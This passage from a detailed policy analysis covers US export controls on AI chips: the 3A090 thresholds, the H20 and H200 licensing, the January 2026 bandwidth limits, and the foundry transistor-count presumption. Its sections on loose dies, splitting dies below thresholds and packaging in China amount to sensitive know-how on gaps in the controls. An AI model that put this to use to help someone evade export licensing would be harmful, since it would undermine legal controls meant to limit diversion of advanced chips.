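- a total of 1,700 GB/s or more for the two together

The H20's memory bandwidth is nearly three times the first limit. Its links to other chips and to the server total about 1,030 GB/s by Nvidia's figures, slightly under the second limit. The third limit can apply to chips below the other two, such as one with 1,300 GB/s of memory bandwidth and 500 GB/s of input/output. Nvidia's L20, another chip designed for the 2023 thresholds, has 864 GB/s of memory bandwidth and a 64 GB/s server connection, so these limits would not affect it.

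Nvidia's filing used the H20's own bandwidth as the benchmark, but the reported limit on memory bandwidth is only 35% of that. The government may have sent the companies different letters, or Nvidia may have summarised its own letter loosely. Nvidia's later products support the lower figure. In August 2025 Reuters reported that the company had designed the RTX6000D for China with conventional graphics memory and a bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s.

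These limits also make the base-die question less important. The small accelerator in the first table has four HBM4 stacks, with a total bandwidth of about 8,200 GB/s. Even if its base dies took it out of 3A090, a maker subject to the April requirement would still need a licence to sell it to China.

By late July the administration had signalled that it might allow H20 sales after all, according to Fortune. It could do so by granting licences while keeping the licence requirement.

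### The January 2026 limits

The January 2026 policy for China and Macau added memory bandwidth to the published rules for complete accelerators. To qualify for case-by-case review, an accelerator must have a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB/s. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines this bandwidth as the combined bandwidth between the integrated circuit and its DRAM, whether the DRAM is inside or outside the package. If all the DRAM is HBM, the exporter multiplies the bandwidth of one stack by the number of stacks.

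| Package | Stacks | GB/s per stack | Total (GB/s) | Below 6,500? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 6 | 800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 8 | 750 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B300 | 8 | 1,000 | 8,000 | No |
| Three HBM4 stacks | 3 | 2,048 | 6,144 | Yes |
| Four HBM4 stacks | 4 | 2,048 | 8,192 | No |

This test does not depend on area, so enlarging the package or dividing the memory into smaller stacks does not help a chip pass. At HBM4's standard speed, a fourth stack makes a chip ineligible for case-by-case review, however low its TPP.

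Memory outside the package can also put a chip over the limit. If a chip had the MI325X's memory plus 550 GB/s of ordinary DRAM on the circuit board, the total would be 6,550 GB/s. The exporter leaves out memory that the chip reaches over an external link only if that bandwidth already counts toward the chip's "interconnect bandwidth", which the applicant reports separately. The definition of interconnect bandwidth excludes links between circuits in the same package. If an accelerator die reaches some of its memory through a processor die beside it in the package, that bandwidth therefore counts toward the DRAM total.

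Applicants must also state how much DRAM is in the package, and the independent laboratory checks that figure along with the bandwidth and the TPP. The policy sets no limit on capacity, even though capacity determines how large a model fits on one chip.

The H20 is well within both limits, and BIS says in its summary that the policy covers the H200 and "less advanced chips". But the paragraph containing the policy deals with items that need a licence because of 3A090 and its related entries, which don't cover the H20. The January policy therefore might not govern a licence required by the April 2025 notice.

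The January limits appear to be still in force in early December 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security amended the same section of the EAR in November, but neither its summary of the changes nor Morrison Foerster's account of the rule mentions withdrawing the limits. Applicants can confirm this in the current text of § 742.6(b)(10).

Records that a House committee released in November show that BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). The entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped". In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that exports of the H200 to China had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). China has its own import approvals, and the first deliveries under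 them came in August (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). The US licences were thought to allow each buyer up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

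## Classifying a die shipped before packaging

A compute die below the 3A090 limits stays outside the entry when an exporter ships it unpackaged, even if the customer plans to combine it with other dies in a package well above those limits. TPP and performance density depend only on what is in the circuit at the time of shipment. Four separate dies with a TPP of 1,500 each are therefore outside both 3A090.a and 3A090.b. A single package containing all four has a TPP of 6,000 and falls under 3A090.a.

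The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) acknowledged this gap in the preamble to its January 2025 rule for foundries and packagers. It warned that when a foundry does not control the final packaging, someone could divert its circuits and package them into products above the 3A090 thresholds. In its example, a customer orders a circuit with slightly fewer than 50 billion transistors, just under the level that BIS had told foundries to treat as a warning sign, and hires an OSAT to build it into a controlled product. In response, BIS now presumes that logic dies from advanced processes are in 3A090.a, and foundries and packagers have to overcome that presumption before they can ship without a licence. But BIS did not change the definitions of TPP and density, and the presumption doesn't bind anyone else, such as a chip designer that takes delivery of its own dies and then exports them.

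### Dies and wafers as integrated circuits

3A090 can apply to a bare die, because a bare die is a monolithic integrated circuit and the entry covers both monolithic and multichip circuits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023) describes a chiplet as "a tiny integrated circuit". The 2025 rule also uses "integrated circuit" for both the die a foundry makes and the package it ends up in. If the term meant only a finished package, the gap would be far larger, because even a Blackwell die could ship outside 3A090.

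The FAQs bring up chiplets to explain how to measure the die area of a finished package. BIS does not seem to have published an answer about a chiplet shipped alone. (The same answer excludes all the area of HBM from the density calculation, because HBM is memory. That supports leaving out even a base die made with FinFETs, although BIS wrote it before such base dies were on the market.)

There is only a weak argument that a die designed for a controlled package should share the package's classification because it is a part of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines a "part" as a single unassembled element that normally can't be taken apart without destroying it or impairing its use, which describes a compute die fairly well. But 3A090 has no paragraph for parts, while some other entries do. The entry for chipmaking equipment, 3B001, extends to specially designed components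 and accessories, and the entry for firearms lists barrels, triggers and magazines. BIS has also written a paragraph controlling the HBM used in accelerators when it is sold separately, but it has written nothing similar for compute dies.

Foundries often ship whole wafers to a packager, which cuts them into dies. Under a note to the older chip entry, 3A001.a, exporters evaluate a wafer against that entry's parameters if the wafer's function is settled, even if it is unfinished. The note probably does not extend to 3A090, because it mentions only the parameters of its own entry, and 3A090 refers to 3A001.a only for examples of integrated circuits. The 3A090 limits could still apply indirectly through 3A001.z, which covers items described in 3A001 that also reach those limits. A wafer of very fast radiation-hardened processors could be covered that way, but few AI chips are in 3A001.

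A finished wafer can be classified without the note. Each die on it is already a complete circuit, with the same TPP before and after it is cut from the wafer, so a wafer of about 60 Blackwell dies is a shipment of about 60 controlled circuits. The exporter should not add their TPPs together, because the manufacturer intends to separate the dies. Adding them would also give absurd results. For example, a phone chip that performs 40 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 320, but a wafer of about 640 such chips, at 100 square millimetres each, would have a total of roughly 205,000.

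Unfinished wafers are harder to classify. A wafer with transistors but no wiring between them cannot yet perform any operations, so an exporter could claim that its TPP is zero. The note to 3A001.a deals with this situation, but 3A090 has no similar note, which helps the exporter's argument. BIS could reply that the design already determines what the circuit will do. Anyone shipping unfinished wafers of a controlled design would be wise to treat them as controlled or ask BIS first.

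### When separate dies become one circuit

The dies become a multichip integrated circuit when the packager bonds them to a common substrate, well before the package is complete. If each of the four dies has a TPP of 1,500 and an area of 75 square millimetres, its performance density is 20.

| What the exporter ships | TPP of each circuit | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| An uncut wafer | 1,500 | Free |
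| Loose dies | 1,500 | Free |
| Two dies bonded together in a stack | 3,000 | 3A090.a |
| Four dies on an interposer, not yet on a package substrate | 6,000 | 3A090.a |
| The finished package | 6,000 | 3A090.a |

A supplier therefore cannot do the difficult bonding in Taiwan and leave only the last steps to a packager in China. The Chinese packager has to place the dies on the interposer, with connections a few dozen micrometres apart, and one badly placed die can ruin the whole assembly. Chinese companies can do this work, so the bonding makes the route more expensive but does not prevent its use.

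Chip designers also receive bare dies as prototypes. On a multi-project wafer, several customers share the cost of one production run, and each gets its own dies. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the US industry's trade group, asked BIS to exempt these wafers from the 2025 presumption. It said the foundry usually ships the prototypes as single dies or as wafers, typically with a few hundred dies per design. It argued, among other things, that the number of transistors on each die is fixed once the foundry cuts the wafer, which reduces the risk that someone will package the dies into a more powerful chip.

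That argument overlooks the central problem, since fixing the die does not limit how many a packager can combine. The association's point about volume is better. As a fallback, the association suggested an exception for up to 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per run for each end user. At a TPP of 1,500 each, 600 dies would make 150 four-die packages, with about the same total TPP as 57 H200s. Ten wafers could hold far more than 600 dies if one customer's design filled them, so a limit counted in dies would be safer.

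### How large a free die can be

A die's TPP equals its density multiplied by its area. A data-centre die with a density of 3.2 or more is free only if its TPP is below 1600, so:

Area of a free die < 1600 ÷ density

At a performance density of 20, a die must be smaller than 80 square millimetres to fall outside 3A090. Dies with a lower density can have a higher TPP and still fall outside it, because the limits in 3A090.b depend on both figures.

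| Density of the die | TPP must be below | Area must be below (mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4,800 | 3,200 |
| 2 | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 2,400 | 800 |
| 3.2 | 1,600 | 500 |
| 5.92 | 1,600 | 270 |
| 10 | 1,600 | 160 |
| 20 | 1,600 | 80 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 40 |

The first two rows have no practical effect on ordinary dies, which lithography limits to about 858 square millimetres. A die of that size or smaller is not controlled if its performance density is below about 2.8.

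A denser die has to be smaller to stay below a total processing performance (TPP) of 1,600 and remain uncontrolled, but the number of dies needed to reach a given total doesn't change. It takes at least ten dies below 1,600 TPP to match an H200 and at least 38 to match a B300. Two dense dies below 1,600 TPP are enough to make a controlled package.

Shipping the dies loose avoids much of the extra cost of using many small chips in separate packages, because the buyer can put ten small dies on one interposer and connect them with fine wiring. The dies still need some extra area for the circuits that send data to their neighbours, and a processor is much harder to design across ten dies than across two.

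Note 2, the exemption for chips outside data centres, could exempt larger dies, because it requires a TPP below 4,800 but sets no density limit. A gaming die with a density of 20 could be exempt at nearly 240 square millimetres. If another company later put two 4,000-TPP dies of this kind in a data-centre accelerator, the package would have a TPP of 8,000. A designer that planned the accelerator from the start could not honestly use the note for the loose dies, because it would have designed them for data centres.

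### Testing real compute dies

Most compute dies in leading accelerators are too powerful to fall within this gap. The table gives approximate figures, which assume that each die does an equal share of its package's work and use published estimates of die area.

| Compute die | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | Shipped alone | Largest free die at that density (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell (B300) | 30,000 | 800 | 37.5 | 3A090.a | 43 |
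| Huawei Ascend 910B | 5,120 | 665 | 7.7 | 3A090.a | 208 |
| AMD MI300X | 2,615 | 115 | 22.7 | 3A090.a | 70 |
| Intel Ponte Vecchio | 839 | 41 | 20.5 | Free | 78 |

The Blackwell and Ascend dies each exceed a TPP of 4,800, so their area does not matter. Huawei has also sold slower versions of the 910B. One reportedly performs 280 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 4,480, but its performance density of about 6.7 still puts it in 3A090.a. The MI300X die is covered only because of its density. AMD could avoid the controls on it by dividing it into two dies with a TPP of about 1,300 each, which would give the accelerator 16 compute dies instead of eight.

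Intel's Ponte Vecchio shows that a designer can build a large accelerator from compute dies that are each well under the limit. It has 16 of these dies, and the package has a TPP of about 13,400, well inside 3A090.a. Intel announced the design before the 2022 rules, so it did not choose small dies to avoid the controls. However, Ponte Vecchio was notoriously complicated to manufacture.

A bare die can also be more strictly controlled than the finished product. Nvidia's H20 was outside 3A090 only because the company had cut the die's performance. With every core working at full speed, the same die would have had a TPP of about 17,300. An exporter therefore needs to know whether the manufacturer has already made the reductions permanent when the die ships. If the manufacturer plans to do this during packaging, the bare die falls under 3A090.a even though the finished chip will be outside 3A090.

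The 910B also illustrates a problem separate from the gap in the definition, which is that TSMC lacked an accurate account of where its dies were going and, probably, of what they could do. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart the Huawei accelerator and found a compute die made by TSMC, although US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. TSMC had made matching dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and stopped supplying it. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei, and BIS added it to the Entity List, its list of restricted companies, in January 2025. If the die had the performance in the table, it needed a licence for China by itself, whoever the customer was, so adding up dies differently would not have changed its classification.

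### Controls that may still apply to a free die

A die outside 3A090 may still need a licence because of who will receive it or how they will use it. Most of these controls depend on what the exporter knows.

| Control | When it covers a free die | What the exporter has to know |
|---|---|---|
| 3A991.p | The die performs at least 8 trillion operations a second | The die's speed |
| Entity List | A listed company is a party to the sale | Who the parties are |
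| Military end use | The die is for military use or a military user in China and certain other countries | The use or the user |
| Supercomputer end use | The die will go into a supercomputer in Macau or a D:5 country, or into a component for one | Where the finished package will be used |
| Chip production end use | A plant in Macau or a D:5 country will use the die in producing chips, and it makes advanced chips | What the plant makes and how it will use the die |
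| Notice from BIS | BIS has told the company that it needs a licence | The terms of the notice |
| General Prohibition Ten | Someone has violated the EAR in connection with the die or is about to | The violation |

In the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can infer it if an exporter deliberately ignores the facts. An exporter that sees a warning sign, or "red flag", has to look into it. If the answers don't resolve the concern, BIS expects the exporter to ask for an advisory opinion or apply for a licence. For example, an exporter should ask questions if a customer orders thousands of dies with die-to-die connections but won't describe the package. But the customer may have an honest reason for secrecy, and the exporter may be unable to check its answers.

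3A991.p covers nearly every die discussed here. A die with a TPP of 1,500 at 16 bits performs about 94 trillion operations a second, almost 12 times the limit. By itself, the classification subjects a die only to anti-terrorism controls, so an ordinary sale to China needs no licence. It matters mainly because other controls, including those on military and supercomputer use, apply to items in 3A991.

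The chip production control has no performance threshold and extends even to items that are not on the Commerce Control List. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains in its FAQs that the control also applies when the exporter knows that a plant produces chips but doesn't know whether they are advanced. However, BIS has generally excluded packaging and testing steps that do not change a circuit's level of technology, even though the EAR's definition of "production" includes assembly. The control therefore probably doesn't cover a plant that only packages dies, though it might cover one that also makes advanced wafers.

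The EAR may not apply at all to a die made outside the United States. The foreign direct product rule for advanced computing covers foreign-made chips that reach the 3A090 limits, and a free die does not reach them. A free die from a Taiwanese foundry would come under the EAR only through another rule, such as those for supercomputers or for certain companies on the Entity List. If no such rule applies, the US government has no authority to require a licence for the die. Nearly all the most advanced compute dies come from Taiwan, so the exporter would have to check this before using the table.

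BIS can also restrict exports by letter, as it did with the H20. In November 2024 Reuters reported that the agency had ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. A letter can cover dies below the published thresholds, but it binds only the companies that receive it.

General Prohibition Ten bars anyone from selling, moving or servicing an item subject to the EAR if they know that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. A US company might plan to ship dies that need no licence of their own to a packager in China, knowing that the packager will combine them into a controlled accelerator and pass it to a customer without a licence. If that transfer would violate the EAR, the company may not ship the dies. The prohibition does not block the shipment if the packager has or will get a licence, or if the EAR do not apply to the finished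 accelerator, because the transfer would then not be a violation.

The EAR also prohibit transactions intended to evade the rules. BIS could use this prohibition against a company that cancelled an order for controlled packages and then sent the same customer the dies with assembly instructions. A company that had always sold small chiplets to many customers would have a good defence, because choosing a product outside the controls is not in itself evasion.

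### Goods shipped in parts

The EAR have some rules for products shipped in pieces, though none was written for chips. Under an interpretation from the Bureau of Industry and Security, a bearing shipped as part of a complete but unassembled machine counts as a component of the machine, and the exporter classifies the machine. Similarly, under a note in the firearms entry, a complete firearm disassembled into a kit counts as a firearm.

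By analogy, a full set of parts for an accelerator might count as the accelerator. A supplier could send a packager 10,000 dies with a TPP of 1,500 each, along with 2,500 interposers and 2,500 substrates that fit four dies apiece. The quantities would match exactly, and BIS could reasonably call the shipment 2,500 unassembled packages. (If the set also included HBM, those stacks would normally need a licence for China anyway.)

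The analogy is limited because a mechanic can reassemble a machine with ordinary tools, while turning loose dies into a package takes a specialised factory and many process steps. BIS also left a kit rule out of 3A090, although it wrote one into the firearms entry. The analogy is weaker still when, as often happens, the supplier sends only the dies and the packager buys the interposers elsewhere. The interpretation probably does not cover dies sold by themselves, but an exporter sending a full set to one destination should ask BIS.

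### After the dies are packaged

The finished package has its own classification, regardless of how its dies were classified when they arrived. If a packager in Malaysia combines four unrestricted dies into an accelerator with a TPP of 6,000, the accelerator is in 3A090.a. Sending it to China would require a licence if the EAR apply to it, as they do to most advanced chips made with US technology. The packager needs to know its product's performance and destination, but not how the foundry classified the dies.

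The licence requirement for companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country also applies to the accelerator, even if it never leaves Malaysia. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued guidance on enforcing this requirement. Its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirms that the guidance applies to 3A090.a circuits and other advanced computing items that contain them. The guidance therefore covers the package but not the loose free die used to make it.

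The US government has much less control when the die is packaged in China. A Chinese packager could need a licence even to deliver the accelerator to a customer in China, since the rules also cover transfers within a country. BIS has previously asserted its authority over chips made in China, warning in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate General Prohibition Ten because Huawei had probably designed or made them with US technology and without the necessary licences. That warning could deter companies that do business with the United States, but BIS has few ways to inspect a Chinese packaging plant or stop a local delivery.

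The controls are weakest when a Chinese company buys unpackaged dies, packages them in its own plant and installs the accelerators in its own data centre. If the company is not on the Entity List and the data centre is neither military nor a supercomputer, the 2025 presumption may be the foundry's only reason to apply for a licence. Once the dies are delivered, BIS has no later sale or re-export to license, and it is debatable whether a company that keeps its own product has made a transfer.

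## Presuming control from a transistor count for the whole package

Since January 2025, a foundry or packager handling an advanced logic chip has had to presume that the chip is a controlled data-centre processor unless certain evidence shows otherwise. That evidence can be a trusted designer's performance figures or a low enough transistor count for the finished package. The transistor count includes dies that have not yet been packaged, while the calculation of total processing performance (TPP) does not. The presumption can therefore restrict loose dies that export-control entry 3A090 does not.

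The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the presumption because foundries often could not tell what they were making. BIS had found that chips below its earlier warning level of 50 billion transistors could also meet the 3A090 limits, and that customers could misstate the performance of their designs. A foundry has the design file, but its contract may forbid it to analyse it, and performance is hard to judge from a layout anyway. BIS wanted facts that are easier to check. The foundry knows which process it used, and it can work out the transistor count with the packager.

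The rule came three months after TechInsights found a TSMC die in Huawei's accelerator. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had also seen persistent attempts to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies. In the announcement, BIS head Alan Estevez said the bureau was "holding foundries accountable for verifying that their chips are not being diverted".

### What a foundry has to assume

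The presumption covers "applicable advanced logic integrated circuits". These are logic circuits that a foundry makes at the "16/14 nanometer node" or below, or with non-planar transistors at any node. Node names no longer match any physical dimension of the chip, so the EAR define the 16/14 nanometer node by reference to a 2016 industry roadmap.

The definition of an applicable advanced logic circuit is slightly wider than that of applicable die area. A planar die made on a 12-nanometre process meets the first definition but does not count towards applicable die area. A planar 28-nanometre die is outside both definitions.

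Under Note 1 to 3A090.a, a foundry or packager that wants to export or transfer such a circuit must presume that the circuit falls under 3A090.a and was designed or marketed for data centres. The second presumption stops the company from relying on the exemption for gaming chips and other products not meant for data centres. A company that can't overcome the presumption must follow all the licence requirements for 3A090.a.

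The presumption also affects which dies the EAR cover. The foreign direct product rule for advanced computing normally excludes an uncontrolled die made in Taiwan, but BIS added a note to that rule referring foundries to the presumption. A Taiwanese foundry must therefore treat the die as subject to the EAR until the foundry overcomes the presumption.

### How to overcome the presumption

Note 1 offers three routes, and a company needs only one of them.

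| Route | Who gives the attestation | What it has to show | Where packaging may take place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | An approved or authorised designer | TPP and performance density outside 3A090.a | No condition |
| Foundry | The foundry, if it packages the chip itself | Transistor count below the limit | Outside Macau and D:5 countries |
| Packager | An approved OSAT that packages the chip | Transistor count below the limit | No condition |

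BIS initially named 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. A committee of US agencies reviews new applicants' business relationships, export-control compliance and ability to prevent diversion. A company cannot join the list if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.

Authorised designers do not go through this review. Under the original terms, a designer qualified if it had its headquarters in Taiwan or in country groups A:1 or A:5, mostly US allies, and had no location or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. It also had to give the foundry information for quarterly reports to BIS on the chips sold. The foundry completes a questionnaire about each authorised designer, covering for example whether the designer lacks a website, is paying too much or shares senior managers with a restricted company. BIS expected this route to cover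 most of the foundries' business, since designers in these places account for the vast majority of foundry revenue.

The designer route still depends on TPP, and the attestation describes the circuit the foundry ships. A trusted designer could truthfully state that a loose die has a TPP of 1,500 and is outside 3A090.a, even if it planned to put four of those dies in one package. The presumption does not prevent this, so BIS relies on these designers' records and on its power to remove companies from the approved list.

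BIS also named 24 approved packagers, including Amkor, ASE, Samsung and TSMC. They and the foundries use the same limits, which depend on when they complete the shipment and whether the package contains HBM.

| Shipment completed | Package with HBM | Package without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 2026 | Below 30 billion | Below 30 billion |
| 2027 | Below 30 billion | Below 35 billion |
| 2028 | Below 30 billion | Unclear |
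| 2029 or later | Below 30 billion | Below 40 billion |

The higher limits presumably leave room for ordinary processors to grow, while HBM remains a sign that a chip is an AI accelerator. The limit of 35 billion transistors applies only to shipments "completed in 2027", and the limit of 40 billion applies from 2029 onwards. Read literally, the rule returns the limit to 30 billion in 2028. BIS probably meant the 35 billion limit to cover 2028 as well, but 30 billion is the safer figure for that year until BIS confirms that.

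Another drafting error, in paragraph d of Note 1, is easier to resolve. The paragraph tells foundries to presume control when the transistor count is "below" these limits, which contradicts the foundry and packager routes. BIS must have meant "exceeding", the word used in the preamble to the January 2025 rule.

### How to count the transistors

The number to compare with the limits is the aggregated approximated transistor count. The EAR define it as the sum of the approximated counts of all the applicable advanced logic dies "within the final package":

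Aggregated approximated transistor count = (density₁ × area₁) + (density₂ × area₂) + … + (densityₙ × areaₙ)

The density is the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, and the area is the die's. Memory layers, passive interposers and older planar dies do not add to the transistor count.

This method can greatly overestimate the transistor count because it uses the density of the process rather than that of the chip design. Nvidia's H200 has an 814-square-millimetre compute die made on a version of TSMC's 5-nanometre process. At 140 million transistors per square millimetre, the estimate is 114 billion, but Nvidia gives the number as 80 billion.

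For close cases, the Bureau of Industry and Security lets the company use standard design verification tools to count the transistors in the GDS file, which contains the chip's layout. An estimate below the limit is therefore enough, while an estimate above it may only mean that the company should count more exactly. A packager would often need help with this count, since it does not normally receive the layout of the dies it assembles. A foundry may need its customer's permission to analyse the file.

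BIS does not publish densities. The next table uses rounded values based on public estimates for leading processes.

| Process | Assumed density (million per mm²) | Area that reaches 30 billion (mm²) | Area that reaches 40 billion (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 nm | 35 | 857 | 1,143 |
| 7 nm | 90 | 333 | 444 |
| 5 nm | 140 | 214 | 286 |
| 3 nm | 215 | 140 | 186 |

### Two packages built from the same die

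Suppose a designer has a 75-square-millimetre compute die with a TPP of 1,500, made on the 5-nanometre process. At about 140 million transistors per square millimetre, the die has about 10.5 billion transistors. The designer plans one package with four of these dies and another with two. Each package also has a 100-square-millimetre input/output die, made on a 12-nanometre FinFET process, and HBM with planar base dies.

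| Part | Transistors in each (billion) | Four-die package (billion) | Two-die package (billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute dies | 10.5 | 42.0 | 21.0 |
| Input/output die | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Interposer and HBM | Not counted | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 45.5 | 24.5 |

Each die on its own has far fewer than 30 billion transistors, but the four-die package is over that limit, so neither the foundry nor the packager can give the attestation unless a more exact count brings the total below it. Without a trusted designer, the foundry has to treat even the loose dies as 3A090.a chips. For the two-die package, an approved packager can attest to 24.5 billion transistors, so the presumption no longer applies.

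The choice of memory could change the second result. If the HBM has FinFET base dies of 120 square millimetres, made on a process as dense as the 5-nanometre one, each base die adds 16.8 billion transistors, so a single stack would bring the two-die package to 41.3 billion. As with die area, it is uncertain whether a base die counts as a logic die. Counting base dies lowers the performance density and raises the transistor count, so a careful company would leave them out of the density calculation and include them in the transistor count.

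### Comparison with total processing performance

The transistor count and the 3A090 thresholds often give different results. The table uses the limit of 30 billion transistors. For the H20, it uses Nvidia's transistor count for the die design that the H20 and H200 share.

| Package | Transistors (billion) | Transistor limit | TPP | Result under 3A090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four small compute dies | 45.5 | Over | 6,000 | 3A090.a |
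| Two small compute dies | 24.5 | Under | 3,000 | 3A090.a |
| Phone processor, 100 mm² at 3 nm | 21.5 | Under | 320 | Free |
| Network switch chip, 600 mm² at 5 nm | 84 | Over | Close to 0 | Free |
| Nvidia H20 | 80 | Over | 2,368 | Free |

The two-die package has a transistor count below the limit, but its performance density of 12 makes it a controlled accelerator under 3A090.a. The packager's attestation removes the presumption but does not change that classification, so the package still needs a licence wherever other 3A090.a chips do. A packager that trusted the count and a designer's false performance figures could ship it without realising that it needs a licence.

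BIS considered it "very unlikely" that a package below the limit would be an advanced AI chip. Whether this is true depends on how much performance a designer can get from each transistor, which has risen quickly.

| Accelerator | Transistors (billion) | TPP | TPP from 30 billion transistors at the same ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 54 | 4,992 | About 2,800 |
| Nvidia H200 | 80 | 15,832 | About 5,900 |
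| Nvidia B300 | 208 | 60,000 | About 8,700 |

A chip just under the transistor limit with the B300's ratio of TPP to transistors would have a TPP well above 4,800. Part of the increase comes from 4-bit arithmetic, and a buyer would need about seven such chips to match one B300. Even so, a fixed transistor limit allows more performance with each generation, and the limit for packages without HBM is also due to rise.

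The network switch has the opposite problem, because it does almost no multiply-accumulates but has too many transistors to qualify for the foundry and packager routes. Large processors for laptops, servers and cars can have the same problem. Most of these chips come from approved or authorised designers, so the burden falls mainly on smaller companies elsewhere.

The H20 is over the limit because the count includes silicon that adds no performance. The count also includes any FinFET area that a designer adds to lower a chip's performance density. In the die-area examples, the chip with a TPP of 4,000 needed more than 2,100 square millimetres of added area to fall outside both paragraphs. Even on a 12-nanometre process, that area would add about 74 billion transistors to the 56 billion in a 400-square-millimetre die made at 5 nanometres. A designer without trusted status therefore can't lower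 density this way and also rely on the transistor count.

The presumption has its strongest effect on loose dies going to a packager in China that is not on the approved list. If the designer has no trusted status either, none of the three routes is available, and the foundry needs a licence whatever the transistor count, even for a die that would be alone in its package. This closes the gap for many of the riskiest orders by restricting who may vouch for the chip.

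The presumption would also have applied to the die that TSMC made for Sophgo. Sophgo could not have been an approved or authorised designer because it is headquartered in China. A 7-nanometre die of 665 square millimetres has an estimated 60 billion transistors, which alone is twice the limit. TSMC would have needed a licence whatever Sophgo said about the chip's performance, unless an exact count had come out at about half the estimate and TSMC or an approved company had done the packaging.

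### Objections from industry

BIS estimated that the rule would lead to 375 more licence applications a year. The Semiconductor Industry Association argued in its *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) that the rule covered many chips of no security interest, and asked for an exemption for circuits with fewer than 10 billion transistors.

If BIS applied that exemption to each die, it would reopen the gap. A 5-nanometre die of 70 square millimetres has about 9.8 billion transistors. At a performance density of 20, it has a TPP of 1,400, so a packager could combine four for a total TPP of 5,600. The association also offered a narrower exemption that would not cover circuits with HBM or an equivalent capability, such as die-to-die connections. This version is much better because dies that work together in one package normally need such connections, and it would still help the makers of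 many small, ordinary chips.

Several of the association's other objections concern how the count works in practice:

- **Timing.** When the designer has no trusted status, a foundry needs the packager's attestation before it can ship the dies. At that point the package does not exist, so the packager can describe only the planned design. The association wanted BIS to drop this step when the foundry is shipping to an approved packager.
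- **Dummy transistors.** Designers add non-working transistors so that manufacturing steps such as etching and polishing affect the whole die evenly. The association asked BIS to exclude them. They make no difference to an estimate based on area, but they could matter in an exact count, where BIS includes "both active and passive" transistors.
- **Test companies.** BIS lets companies that only test chips apply for the approved list. The association said that only the company doing the packaging can check the count.
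- **Foundries' own test chips.** A foundry may send chips to a packager just to check its manufacturing process, and then get them back. The association asked BIS to exempt them, which seems low-risk as long as the foundry keeps them.

The timing problem is hard to avoid in any rule that counts dies before they are packaged together. The foundry has to rely on a plan that the customer could change later. A second attestation after packaging would show whether the finished product matched the plan, but it would come too late to stop the dies from leaving the foundry.

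The association also asked whether approval covers a company's subsidiaries, and whether a parent's attestation is enough when its packaging site is in a D:5 country. The packager route has no location requirement, so the answer affects whether an approved company could use the transistor count for work it does in China.

### Changes since January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security corrected the entry in February 2025, mainly because one row of its licence table mistakenly excluded 3A090.a from a control that was supposed to cover it. The correction confirmed that a chip under the presumption needed a licence for every destination. The bureau also reprinted Note 1 without fixing the missing limit for 2028 or the word "below".

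The worldwide requirement came from the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule, and Morrison Foerster says it was unclear which parts of that rule were still valid. Since the November 2026 rule, the presumption creates a licence requirement only where a 3A090.a chip would need a licence. That includes shipments to Malaysia and Singapore, which both have large packaging industries.

A licence exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing lets companies send chips to many private firms outside Macau and the D:5 countries for development or production. Under the 2025 text, however, a 3A090.a chip is eligible only if an approved or authorised designer created it. The November rule kept the exception, according to Morrison Foerster.

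Authorised status was due to become temporary after April 13, 2026. A designer would then have had to apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for approval, and would have lost the status if BIS did not approve the application within 180 days. In April, BIS moved the date to December 31, 2026, to give companies more time to apply and itself more time to process the applications. It expected the delay to lead to about 20 more approved designers.

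It is not entirely clear when the 180 days begin. Under Note 1, they run from the day the designer applies, so a company that applies on December 31 keeps its status until June 29, 2027. But a company that applied in May 2026 and is still waiting for an answer would lose its status as soon as the new system begins. The summary of the April rule suggests that applicants get 180 days after December 31, which would be fairer to those who applied early. The summary also treats December 31 as a deadline for applications, whereas Note 1 sets none, so a designer that wants to keep its status should apply before that date.

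The Bureau of Industry and Security says the November rule gives designers fewer ways to overcome the presumption if they are located in places where advanced chips need a licence. The aim is to give the government oversight of companies from those places that use foundries in third countries. Morrison Foerster says the change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorised, and that it depends on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered.

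According to the Korean trade journalist 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, the foundry and packager routes no longer apply if the designer or its ultimate parent is based in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. These designers can use only the designer route. A Singaporean company can apply for approval, but a Chinese company cannot, so a foundry working for a Chinese company needs a licence.

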